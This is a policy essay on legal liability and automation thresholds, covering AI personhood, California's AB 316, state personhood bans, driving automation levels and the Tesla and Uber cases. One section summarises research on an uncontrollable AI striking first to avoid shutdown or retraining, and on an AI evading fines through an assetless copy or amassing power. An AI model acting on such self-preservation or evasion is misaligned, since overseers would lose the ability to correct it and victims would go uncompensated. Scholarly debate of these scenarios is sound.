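A legal person with few assets creates the same problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for have too little reason to be careful, because they ignore the losses that would fall on others. The University of San Diego (2025), whose Children's Advocacy Institute sponsored California's bill on AI liability, told the state's governor that an AI has no liability insurance and no bank account. If the law let developers blame the AI, victims would get nothing and developers would lose a reason to take care.

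Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of causing one accident that does $10 million of harm. A precaution costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance, which makes it worth taking because it prevents an expected $100,000 of harm a year. The maker will take it only if it saves the maker more than $60,000 a year. In the table, the maker supplies the AI's assets, gets them back if there is no accident, and pays any insurance premium, which equals the expected claims.

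| Who pays for the accident | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the maker take it? | Compensation paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker, who can pay in full | $100,000 | Yes | $10m |
| The AI, with $1m of assets | $10,000 | No | $1m |
| The AI, with $7m of assets | $70,000 | Yes | $7m |
| The AI, with full insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | $100,000 | Yes | $10m |
| The AI, with full insurance, but the insurer cannot check | $0 | No | $10m |

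Requiring the AI to hold more than $6 million in capital would restore the maker's incentive to take care here, though victims would be fully compensated only at $10 million. But capital requirements can also keep out small firms whose products are worth having, a drawback Shavell examined in a 2005 paper. Compulsory insurance ties up less money, but Shavell found that it improves care only if insurers can observe how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. If they can't, insurance compensates the victims but removes whatever incentive the maker had to be careful.

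That condition may be hard to meet for new AI systems. The European Parliament noted in 2020 that insurers lacked data on the risks of AI, and expected that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would produce a uniform product with disproportionately high premiums. An insurer without such data might charge careless and careful developers the same price. Better accident records and access to developers' safety documents would help, as would a deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of each claim.

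If a legislature can make the maker fund the AI's insurance, it can also require the maker to insure itself, without making the AI a legal person. Personhood therefore adds little when the maker is known and has money. It creates a danger if lawmakers grant it before requiring the funding.

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue that people could use artificial legal persons as liability shields, and that a robot could violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold it effectively to account. They cite the International Tin Council as a warning. Governments had set up the council to stabilize the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the member governments did not owe its creditors the money, because the council was a separate legal person.

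The Tin Council had nothing to do with AI, so its failure is only limited evidence about AI personhood. It shows that separate legal status can leave creditors unpaid even when an organization is backed by wealthy governments. But it also shows that creditors can be left unpaid without a new kind of legal person. A developer can already put a risky AI product in a subsidiary with very few assets.

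### The case for some legal status

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes a practical case for giving some AI systems legal status, and it is more careful than the Parliament's brief suggestion of 2017. An advanced agent might commit a crime or injure someone without any human or company being at fault. If the agent pursues its own goals, it needs money or computing power to achieve them. A court could fine it or cut off its computing power, which would give it a reason to obey the law whether or not it was conscious.

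Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, develop the idea furthest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider a powerful AI whose goals conflict with ours. If it has no rights, humans may switch it off or retrain it whenever they choose, so it has little to lose by attacking first. Humans can see this, which gives them a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage could remove both sides' reason to attack, because each would gain more from years of trade than from conflict.

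Their argument depends partly on uncontrollability, because if humans could reliably correct or stop the AI, they would have no need to bargain with it. But the AI must also plan ahead and care about what it could lose. A malfunctioning robot that nobody can stop does neither, so a fine would not change its behaviour. Operating without human intervention is not the test, since a robot vacuum cleaner does that.

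AI Frontiers acknowledges that there is little evidence yet that legal penalties would influence an AI system in the intended way, and that property rights might help a hostile AI accumulate wealth and power. An AI system might also try to escape a fine by moving its work to a copy that owns nothing, and a court would then have to decide whether the copy owed the fine.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants for practical reasons, and argue that these can be granted separately. A legislature could allow AI systems to be sued and penalized without giving them a vote or deciding whether they have feelings. Admiralty law already does something similar with ships. A claimant can ask a court to seize a ship and sell it to pay a debt, which is useful when the owner is abroad or unknown.

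An AI agent could also leave a victim with nobody to sue if it ran on rented servers and paid its own bills after its owner had died or disappeared, even if it were easy to switch off. A fund attached to the agent would give the victim a source of compensation. The case for such a fund depends on there being no responsible person, so it need not reward developers for making systems harder to control, though it could reward them for becoming hard to find.

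Both proposals can avoid the liability shield if the AI is liable alongside its makers and users, not in place of them. A developer would then gain nothing by building an AI that qualified as a person. Legislators might drop that condition under pressure from industry, and whether they keep it matters more than which theory they choose. Neither theory gives much reason to change the status of today's systems. AI Frontiers itself concludes that large language models probably should not receive legal personhood now, because existing law, possibly including strict liability, can deal with the harm they cause.

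### California bars the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly approved the final text of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, and it became law on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

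The law has no autonomy threshold. It covers any system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it explicitly includes systems with different levels of autonomy. The same rule therefore applies to a search engine and to an agent that works alone for a week, and a developer can't improve its legal position merely by removing human involvement.

Defendants had rarely tried the argument, although the law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers have. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of the argument succeeding. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is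 responsible for its own actions", called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed the California bill, warned that it would stop defendants from arguing that a harm was unforeseeable or that they had designed their system carefully, and so risk creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed, saying that plaintiffs would still have to prove their case on the usual grounds. The legislature then added a clause expressly preserving defendants' right to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

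That clause answers TechNet, but it leaves open much of the argument the law was meant to close. The California State Assembly's final analysis describes the bill as ruling out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably. Under the enacted text, however, a defendant may not plead that the AI acted autonomously but may present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did. A court might separate the two arguments by asking what the developer tested, what it knew and what a careful company would have expected. On that reading, XYZ still loses because it skipped the tests, but a developer that tested well and had a truly novel failure could win. The law therefore removes any reward for autonomy itself, but may still reward unpredictability to a lesser extent.

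Under AB 316, the firm in the dosing example could not blame its software for a fatal dose, but the clause on the fault of others would let it blame the pharmacist who clicked "approve", even if that supervision was only nominal. The law therefore removes the exemption that favoured the unsupervised design but keeps the liability shield for the badly supervised one. Courts can limit that protection by asking whether the pharmacist had a realistic chance to notice the error.

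Unpredictability can also help a developer by making a design defect harder to prove. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In a commentary on the growing number of such claims against AI companies, The National Law Review notes that the usual analysis of design defects, which looks for a feature the company should have designed differently, is difficult to apply to AI. Developers may answer that no identifiable piece of programming produced a particular output, and often nobody knows exactly why the model produced it. AB 316 does not remove this difficulty, because the plaintiff has to prove the defect before the developer needs any defence.

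### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, twelve states had considered bills of this general kind by September 2026, and four had enacted them.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
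| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, by 94 votes to 2 |
| Ohio | Bill introduced in the 2025–2026 session |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 |

The laws differ in how much they focused on AI. Idaho's also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and the debate at the time was mainly about animal rights and environmentalism. Tennessee's law, as summarized in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

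Supporters of bills that deny AI personhood have several motives. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, compares AI to a tool that should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentions people who try to marry AI companions. The sponsor of Ohio's bill has appealed to the religious belief that only humans are made in God's image. Liability is also a recurring concern. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's bill was meant to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal that would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

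These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems were not legal persons in those states before. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues that Utah's legislature violated the separation of powers by restricting judges in this way.

Critics object that the bans are premature. An article in The Regulatory Review criticizes all of them for lacking an expiry date or a provision for scientific review, and suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislature to renew the ban after ten years. This would have little downside and would keep the protection in the meantime. But the article overstates the problem when it says the laws close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them. The critics have a stronger case against clauses declaring that AI cannot be conscious, because deciding who pays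 for an accident doesn't require settling that question, as the example of companies shows.

A ban on AI personhood only partly protects victims. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills, argues that refusing to let an AI be liable does not make companies more accountable. This seems right where the law merely defines the word "person". Such a law keeps an AI from becoming the defendant, but a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

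The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would make the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for harm it caused, and developers could be liable for defects. Owners would have to supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety. This duty depends on the possible harm, not on how independently the system works. A victim could also hold a parent company liable by showing, for example, that it had intentionally underfunded its AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. But intent is hard to prove, and the victim would have to prove it after the accident, when the subsidiary's money might already be gone. Requiring the subsidiary to carry insurance from the start would avoid both problems.

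## Driving automation and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

American states have had autonomy thresholds for cars since Nevada passed its law in 2011, long enough to see how companies respond to them. Many of these laws now depend on J3016, an SAE International document that sorts driving automation into six levels. A car usually starts to count as autonomous at Level 3.

### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

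J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, and watching for and responding to hazards. It does not include choosing where to go. The same concept appears in the *Order to Adopt*, the testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued in April 2026. A system may be able to do the whole task only in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. If the system fails or leaves those conditions, someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop. This is called the fallback.

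| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, within its design conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

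J3016 counts only sustained control, so an emergency brake that acts for a second doesn't raise a car above Level 0. This avoids the mistake in Nevada's first law, which accidentally covered ordinary cars with collision avoidance.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's job more than the car's abilities. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road constantly and notice problems without warning, while a Level 3 driver may read a book until the car signals them to take over. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that some Level 2 systems turn at junctions and stop at red lights, and that an advanced one might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. BMW's Level 3 system, by contrast, worked only in slow motorway traffic.

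J3016 assigns levels by design intent, meaning what the manufacturer built the feature to do, so testing how well a car drives will not reveal its level. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with an attentive owner look much the same from outside, because in both a person watches software drive and intervenes when something goes wrong. Koopman concludes that the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". A high level also does not mean that a car drives safely. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) stresses that J3016 is "explicitly not a safety standard", and accuses the industry of promoting it as a basis for safety rules anyway.

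### What the law attaches to Level 3

In California, a company must test Level 3, 4 or 5 cars with a safety driver and then without one before putting them on the market. Ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Once its cars are on the road, it must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and police can send it a notice when one breaks a traffic rule. These duties do not apply to a company selling a Level 2 system, however well or badly the system drives.

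Federal crash reporting uses the same line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. If a car hits a wall and has to be towed, the company must report the crash if the system was Level 3, but at Level 2 it must do so only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. NHTSA justifies the stricter rule on the grounds that the systems are more automated and some of the cars are driverless. That is a fair reason to want more reports about driverless cars, but the rule gives the agency less information about the Level 2 systems already in millions of vehicles.

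Liability also shifts towards the manufacturer at Level 3, because a manufacturer that invites the driver to look away can no longer argue that the driver should have been watching. Market analysts at S&P Global summarize the position as manufacturer liability from Level 3 upwards and driver liability below it, but this is too simple. In Germany, where drivers could use most of the early Level 3 systems, the car's keeper and the keeper's insurer have to compensate victims whoever or whatever was driving, although the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. American juries can also find a manufacturer partly at fault for a Level 2 crash.

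A manufacturer can therefore avoid substantial costs by staying at Level 2, which Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole. The dosing firm similarly avoided a $5 million audit by adding a pharmacist.

### Uber's supervised cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit. California's statute, as reproduced by LegiScan, defined autonomous technology as technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" and excluded driver-assistance systems that lacked this capability. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because they needed a person to monitor them constantly.

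A literal reading of the definition supported Uber. But the same statute required a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be ready to take over. On Uber's reading, no car with such a driver would have been autonomous, so those requirements would never have applied. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made this objection at the time and repeated it five years later (Smith, in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*). He suggested reading "capability" as the ability to drive at all, even if not yet safely, in the sense that some children can drive a car. A test driver is there because the car can't yet drive safely on its own.

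The DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars within about a week, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which required no permit. The California permit cost only $150, but holders had to report crashes and each time a human took over. Moving the cars was an easier way to avoid the rule than winning the argument about definitions. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. A California permit might not have prevented her death, since it did not require anyone to check that the safety driver was watching the road.

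When California rewrote its testing regulations in 2018, it expanded the definition of an autonomous test vehicle to include one that performed the driving task but required a person to "continuously supervise" it (California DMV, 2018). This defeated Uber's argument. But the regulations still excluded driver-assistance systems that could not perform the driving task for a sustained period without "constant control or active monitoring" (California DMV, 2020). A system that drives the whole way but needs constant watching seems to fit both descriptions.

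### Tesla's Level 2 label

By 2021 Tesla was letting selected customers use a beta version of its Full Self-Driving software on public roads. It told the DMV that the software was a Level 2 driver-assistance feature, so neither the company nor the customers needed a testing permit.

Critics answered that the Level 2 label reflected the software's current limits rather than its purpose. Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the software was capable of Level 3 or 4 and that Tesla's customers were therefore testing it illegally. Smith distinguished a system's functional level, what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. In these terms, Full Self-Driving was functionally Level 2 and aspirationally an automated driving system.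 Later versions of J3016 support classifying a prototype by its goal, stating that it is "incorrect to classify" an automated feature as driver assistance merely because a driver has to supervise it during road tests.

Smith had defended Tesla's older Autopilot system in 2016, arguing that Tesla's cars were on the road mainly because their owners wanted to go somewhere, while Uber's were there to develop the technology. He changed his view because Tesla had since adopted the name "full self-driving", called the software a beta, and picked customers to try it under instructions much like the legal rules for test drivers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had also said that the company could not test every configuration internally, "hence public beta".

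Tesla nevertheless had a reasonable case. The regulations excluded systems that needed active monitoring, and its system did. Tesla warned customers that the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. A Level 3 label would have been dangerous if customers had taken it as permission to look away. A test based only on aspirations would also be hard to limit, because almost every company that sells lane-keeping software hopes to sell something better later. Smith's test is narrower because it also relies on the beta release and the chosen testers.

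Both sides could be right because Tesla used the label both to tell drivers to keep watching, which was correct, and to tell the state that no permit was necessary, which doesn't follow. Tesla's marketing weakened its position further. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that a 2016 Autopilot advertisement said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". That plainly describes nominal supervision, although the footage later turned out to be staged.

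California has since moved towards the critics' position. A 2025 bill reproduced by LegiPlex shows that the statute, as amended in 2024, already referred to Level 3 and above. Under the April 2026 rules, a vehicle is autonomous if it can operate at those levels or is "designed with the goal" of doing so. Whether a person monitors the vehicle does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The DMV may also use evidence other than the manufacturer's own label. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists the kinds of evidence it may consider, including the company's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. This makes relabelling harder, since a company would have to hide from the DMV a goal that it advertises to customers and investors.

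The *Final Statement of Reasons* also records the end of a reporting rule that had created its own incentive for companies. Permit holders used to report every disengagement (each time the car left autonomous mode), even when a test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV dropped the requirement because the counts were a poor measure of safety. They had also made the software look worse when test drivers were cautious. Companies now report takeovers that follow a system failure serious enough to affect the driving.

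### Robotaxis in 2026

Tesla has run what it calls a robotaxi service in the San Francisco area, with a person driving or supervising each car. In March 2026 the news site Electrek reported that an official of the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, had described the service as a chauffeur service with a limousine permit. Tesla had not applied for the commission's autonomous vehicle permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

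The classification affects revenue as well as paperwork. Under the DMV's rules, members of the public may ride in an autonomous test vehicle only if the company receives no payment. A chauffeur with a limousine permit can charge a fare, even if software does most of the driving. The April definition allows the DMV to decide that such cars are autonomous, but the DMV has to be willing to use that power against a company with a plausible argument and good lawyers.

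Tesla's Cybercab is harder to present as driver assistance because it has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. By November 2026 the two-seater was in service in some American cities (Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026)). Koopman warns that a company could still claim Level 2 status for such a car by employing a remote supervisor, who might be watching ten vehicles at once. He would regulate a car as an autonomous vehicle if anyone can control its motion remotely, whatever level the manufacturer claims. California now sets training requirements and qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants.

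For cars clearly at Level 3 or above, regulators have turned to limits that have little to do with the car's level. Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas. In August 2026 the regulator allowed 10, capped their speed at 45 miles an hour and barred them from airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). California's DMV can likewise restrict a fleet's size, speed, location and operation in bad weather. These limits reduce the harm a faulty system could do while the regulator learns more about it.

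Federal policy is changing too. NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, for which NHTSA wants to develop objective, repeatable tests. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that would set federal safety standards, went to a House subcommittee in February, according to Cannon's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Tests of behaviour would be a better guide to danger than an automation level. But the planned tests are for automated driving systems, so a supervised car that made the same mistakes would not be subject to them.

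### Mercedes and BMW return to Level 2

Tesla's critics say the company claims too low a level of automation. Two German carmakers went further in 2026 and gave up Level 3 systems they were already selling. Mercedes-Benz had introduced Drive Pilot in the S-Class and EQS in 2022, and BMW had offered Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series from March 2024. German drivers could legally read or watch a film while these systems drove in slow motorway traffic. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, both companies left the option out of the updated models and turned to advanced Level 2 systems.

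BMW's old and new systems differ in more than their level:

| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 | 2 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Driver may look away | Yes | No |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450, with a city assistant, in the iX3 |

BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Hardware cost was also a factor, since the Level 3 system needed lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance (electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*). BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet strong enough to make Level 3 profitable, though the company would pursue it if that changed. Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025 for similar reasons.

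S&P Global accepts these explanations but adds liability, which it lists with high development costs and regulatory hurdles as the main reasons for the industry's shift. If that is right, two of Europe's leading carmakers put a human back in charge because the law made the alternative expensive, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Mercedes and BMW knew about the liability when they launched their Level 3 systems, so it cannot easily explain why they withdrew in 2026. By then, a supervised system could do more for a quarter of the price. Approval was easier too. United Nations rules allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to bring them into its own law, and only a few have. electrive reports that BMW's Level 2 approval allows it to use the new system in 60 countries. Cost, demand, approval and liability all favoured the same decision, and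 two companies are too few to separate their effects.

Cost and liability also partly overlap as explanations. A manufacturer that lets the driver watch a film has to make sure the car can cope until the driver is ready to take over, which requires better sensors, more testing and a lower speed limit. Some of what BMW calls cost is therefore the expense of accepting responsibility. That expense would exist even without a legal threshold, because a car that nobody is supervising needs to be more reliable.

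Other companies still consider Level 3 worthwhile. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen started testing Level 3 in Hefei, China, in October 2026 and aimed to deliver cars in 2027. S&P Global expects Level 3 to grow more slowly than advanced Level 2, but not to disappear. Watching what carmakers do as sensors get cheaper would better test the liability explanation. If they stay at Level 2 in places where manufacturers bear the liability and move to Level 3 in places where they do not, the case for that explanation will be much stronger.

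Even if liability did cause the retreat, the result is not necessarily perverse. BMW's drivers have to watch the road again, and an attentive driver with good assistance may well be safer than a Level 3 system. But the new system works at up to 130 km/h instead of 60, and a car at the higher speed has nearly five times the kinetic energy. Whether the change makes the roads safer depends on how well drivers supervise the system.

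### How well people supervise a car

Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to keep their attention on a dull task. According to Koopman, supervision also gets worse as automation gets better. A driver whose car misses half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one. If the car has stopped correctly 999 times in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it fails to stop at the next.

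Better software may therefore do little to improve safety. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of them (the figures are invented). One error gets through every 20,000 miles. The manufacturer then makes the software ten times more reliable, so that it errs every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of the errors. One still gets through every 20,000 miles. If the driver had kept catching 95%, one would have gotten through every 200,000 miles.

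A drive can go from normal to fatal in around ten seconds or less, according to Koopman, while a person who has stopped paying attention may take tens of seconds to understand what is happening. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

The Tempe crash shows that paying a safety driver to watch the car does not solve the problem. An ordinary owner has less training than she did and more reason to do something else. George McGee, a Tesla driver in Florida, ignored the warnings to pay attention so often that Autopilot shut itself off 23 times in the three months he owned the car. Tesla called these shut-offs "strikeouts". According to Marquette Law School, he could end one by putting the car into park and then back into drive.

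We know about both drivers because someone died, so they are not a fair sample, but recent investigations suggest that the problem is not confined to them. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). An attentive driver would normally see a stopped vehicle. NHTSA is also examining 3.2 million Teslas after nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. EVXL reports that in all nine the system failed to detect that its view of the road had deteriorated.

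National crash data can't show whether supervised cars are more dangerous than autonomous ones. NHTSA publishes reports of crashes up to 15 May 2026, but it doesn't require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with a hundred crashes might therefore be safer than one with ten. The reporting rules also differ by level, so the totals include minor crashes for Levels 3 to 5 but omit many of them for Level 2.

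NHTSA never learns of some crashes. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars send little data home may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer that collects detailed data will seem to have more crashes for that reason alone. Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated ones, or automated systems as Level 2. They can ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its design conditions, and the description of what happened. These details make up much of what a researcher would need to judge whether supervision had failed. A 2025 amendment cut the paperwork further, and the law firm Sidley says in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that it "significantly eases" some of the reporting duties.

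Supervision can be stronger than this. Koopman recommends cameras that track the driver's eyes, and cars that slow down and eventually stop if the driver fails to respond. He also wants the car, not the driver, to enforce the limits on where the system may operate. United Nations rules for advanced Level 2 systems already require constant monitoring of the driver. Drivers find ways to cheat, such as wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the wheel so they seem to be looking at the road. Even so, supervision by a monitored driver is closer to design A in the hospital example, where pharmacists had a real chance to catch mistakes, than to design B.

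### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

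Tempe fits the idea fairly well. Official investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's distraction, but they also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have been watching the road, but she was the only one convicted even though Uber had disabled the emergency brake and built a system that could not alert her.

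In April 2019, McGee was driving through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims, and Tesla blamed him for the crash.

In August 2025, in the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share was $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Marquette Law School notes that in an earlier case, the first trial over such a crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not at fault.

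The plaintiffs mainly challenged how Tesla had arranged for drivers to supervise Autopilot. The system was meant for divided highways without cross traffic, yet McGee could switch it on along a two-lane road with a stop sign. The plaintiffs also argued that the car did too little to keep him attentive. He had received a strikeout on that drive, and an expert testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

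Tesla's supporters say the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety functions, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that stronger automatic braking might have caused other collisions by making cars stop for hazards that were not there. The brief warns that companies will leave out useful technology if courts treat manufacturers as insurers of reckless drivers.

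The argument is persuasive about automatic braking but much less so about the lockout. Tesla's car had already detected that McGee was not paying attention and shut Autopilot off, so keeping it off for longer would have required no new sensor. The brief is more persuasive about punitive damages than about the lockout, since the jury held McGee mainly responsible, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes.

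The verdict only partly supports Elish's idea, because the driver took most of the blame but not all of it. McGee is also a poor example of someone with little control, since he had his foot on the accelerator. The jury still held Tesla partly responsible, so manufacturers can't rely on a human driver to shield them completely from liability. This case may have ended so differently from the Tempe one partly because civil juries can divide fault by percentage, whereas the Tempe prosecutors had to decide whom to charge.

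Even so, the jury valued the losses at about $129 million, and McGee's share of the fault saved Tesla some $86 million in compensation. The punitive damages were larger than that saving, but they may not survive the appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). If the court removed only the punitive damages, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would pay for a third of the harm from a Level 2 crash, while at Level 3 it might have to pay for all of it.

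### The case for keeping the levels

Drivers need to know whether it is all right to look away from the road, which they can tell from a car's automation level but not from a rating of its overall risk. A Level 2 car with excellent software may be less likely to crash than a mediocre Level 3 car, but its driver still has to watch the road because the designers relied on someone watching.

The levels also place duties on whoever is doing the driving. It would be unfair to fine a passenger for a red light that the car ran by itself, so California sends notices to the manufacturer when the car is in autonomous mode. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also makes a company responsible for the driving. Level 3 is a sensible place for this change because it is where the law stops requiring anyone in the car to watch the road. In driving, the threshold marks a transfer of work from a person to a machine,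 whereas human presence is a poor measure of danger in a hospital's dosing software.

The levels cannot justify leaving Level 2 so lightly regulated. Lawmakers could keep using the line between Levels 2 and 3 to decide who is driving and still impose safety duties on both sides of it, which would give manufacturers less reason to choose the lower level. Koopman has also proposed holding manufacturers to the standard of a careful human driver. For supervised cars, the obvious duties are to check that the driver is paying attention and to stop the system from operating on roads it cannot handle. Those duties would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the road through Key Largo, but they would not have kept him from pressing the accelerator while he looked for his phone.

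## Weapons definitions that turn on who selects the target

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, depends on who selects the target, much as the levels of driving automation depend on who watches the road. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required its senior officials to approve most weapons that can select a target and attack it without an operator. The directive binds the armed forces, not their suppliers, but a company that hopes to sell a weapon has good reason to build one that the Pentagon can approve quickly.

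### Directive 3000.09

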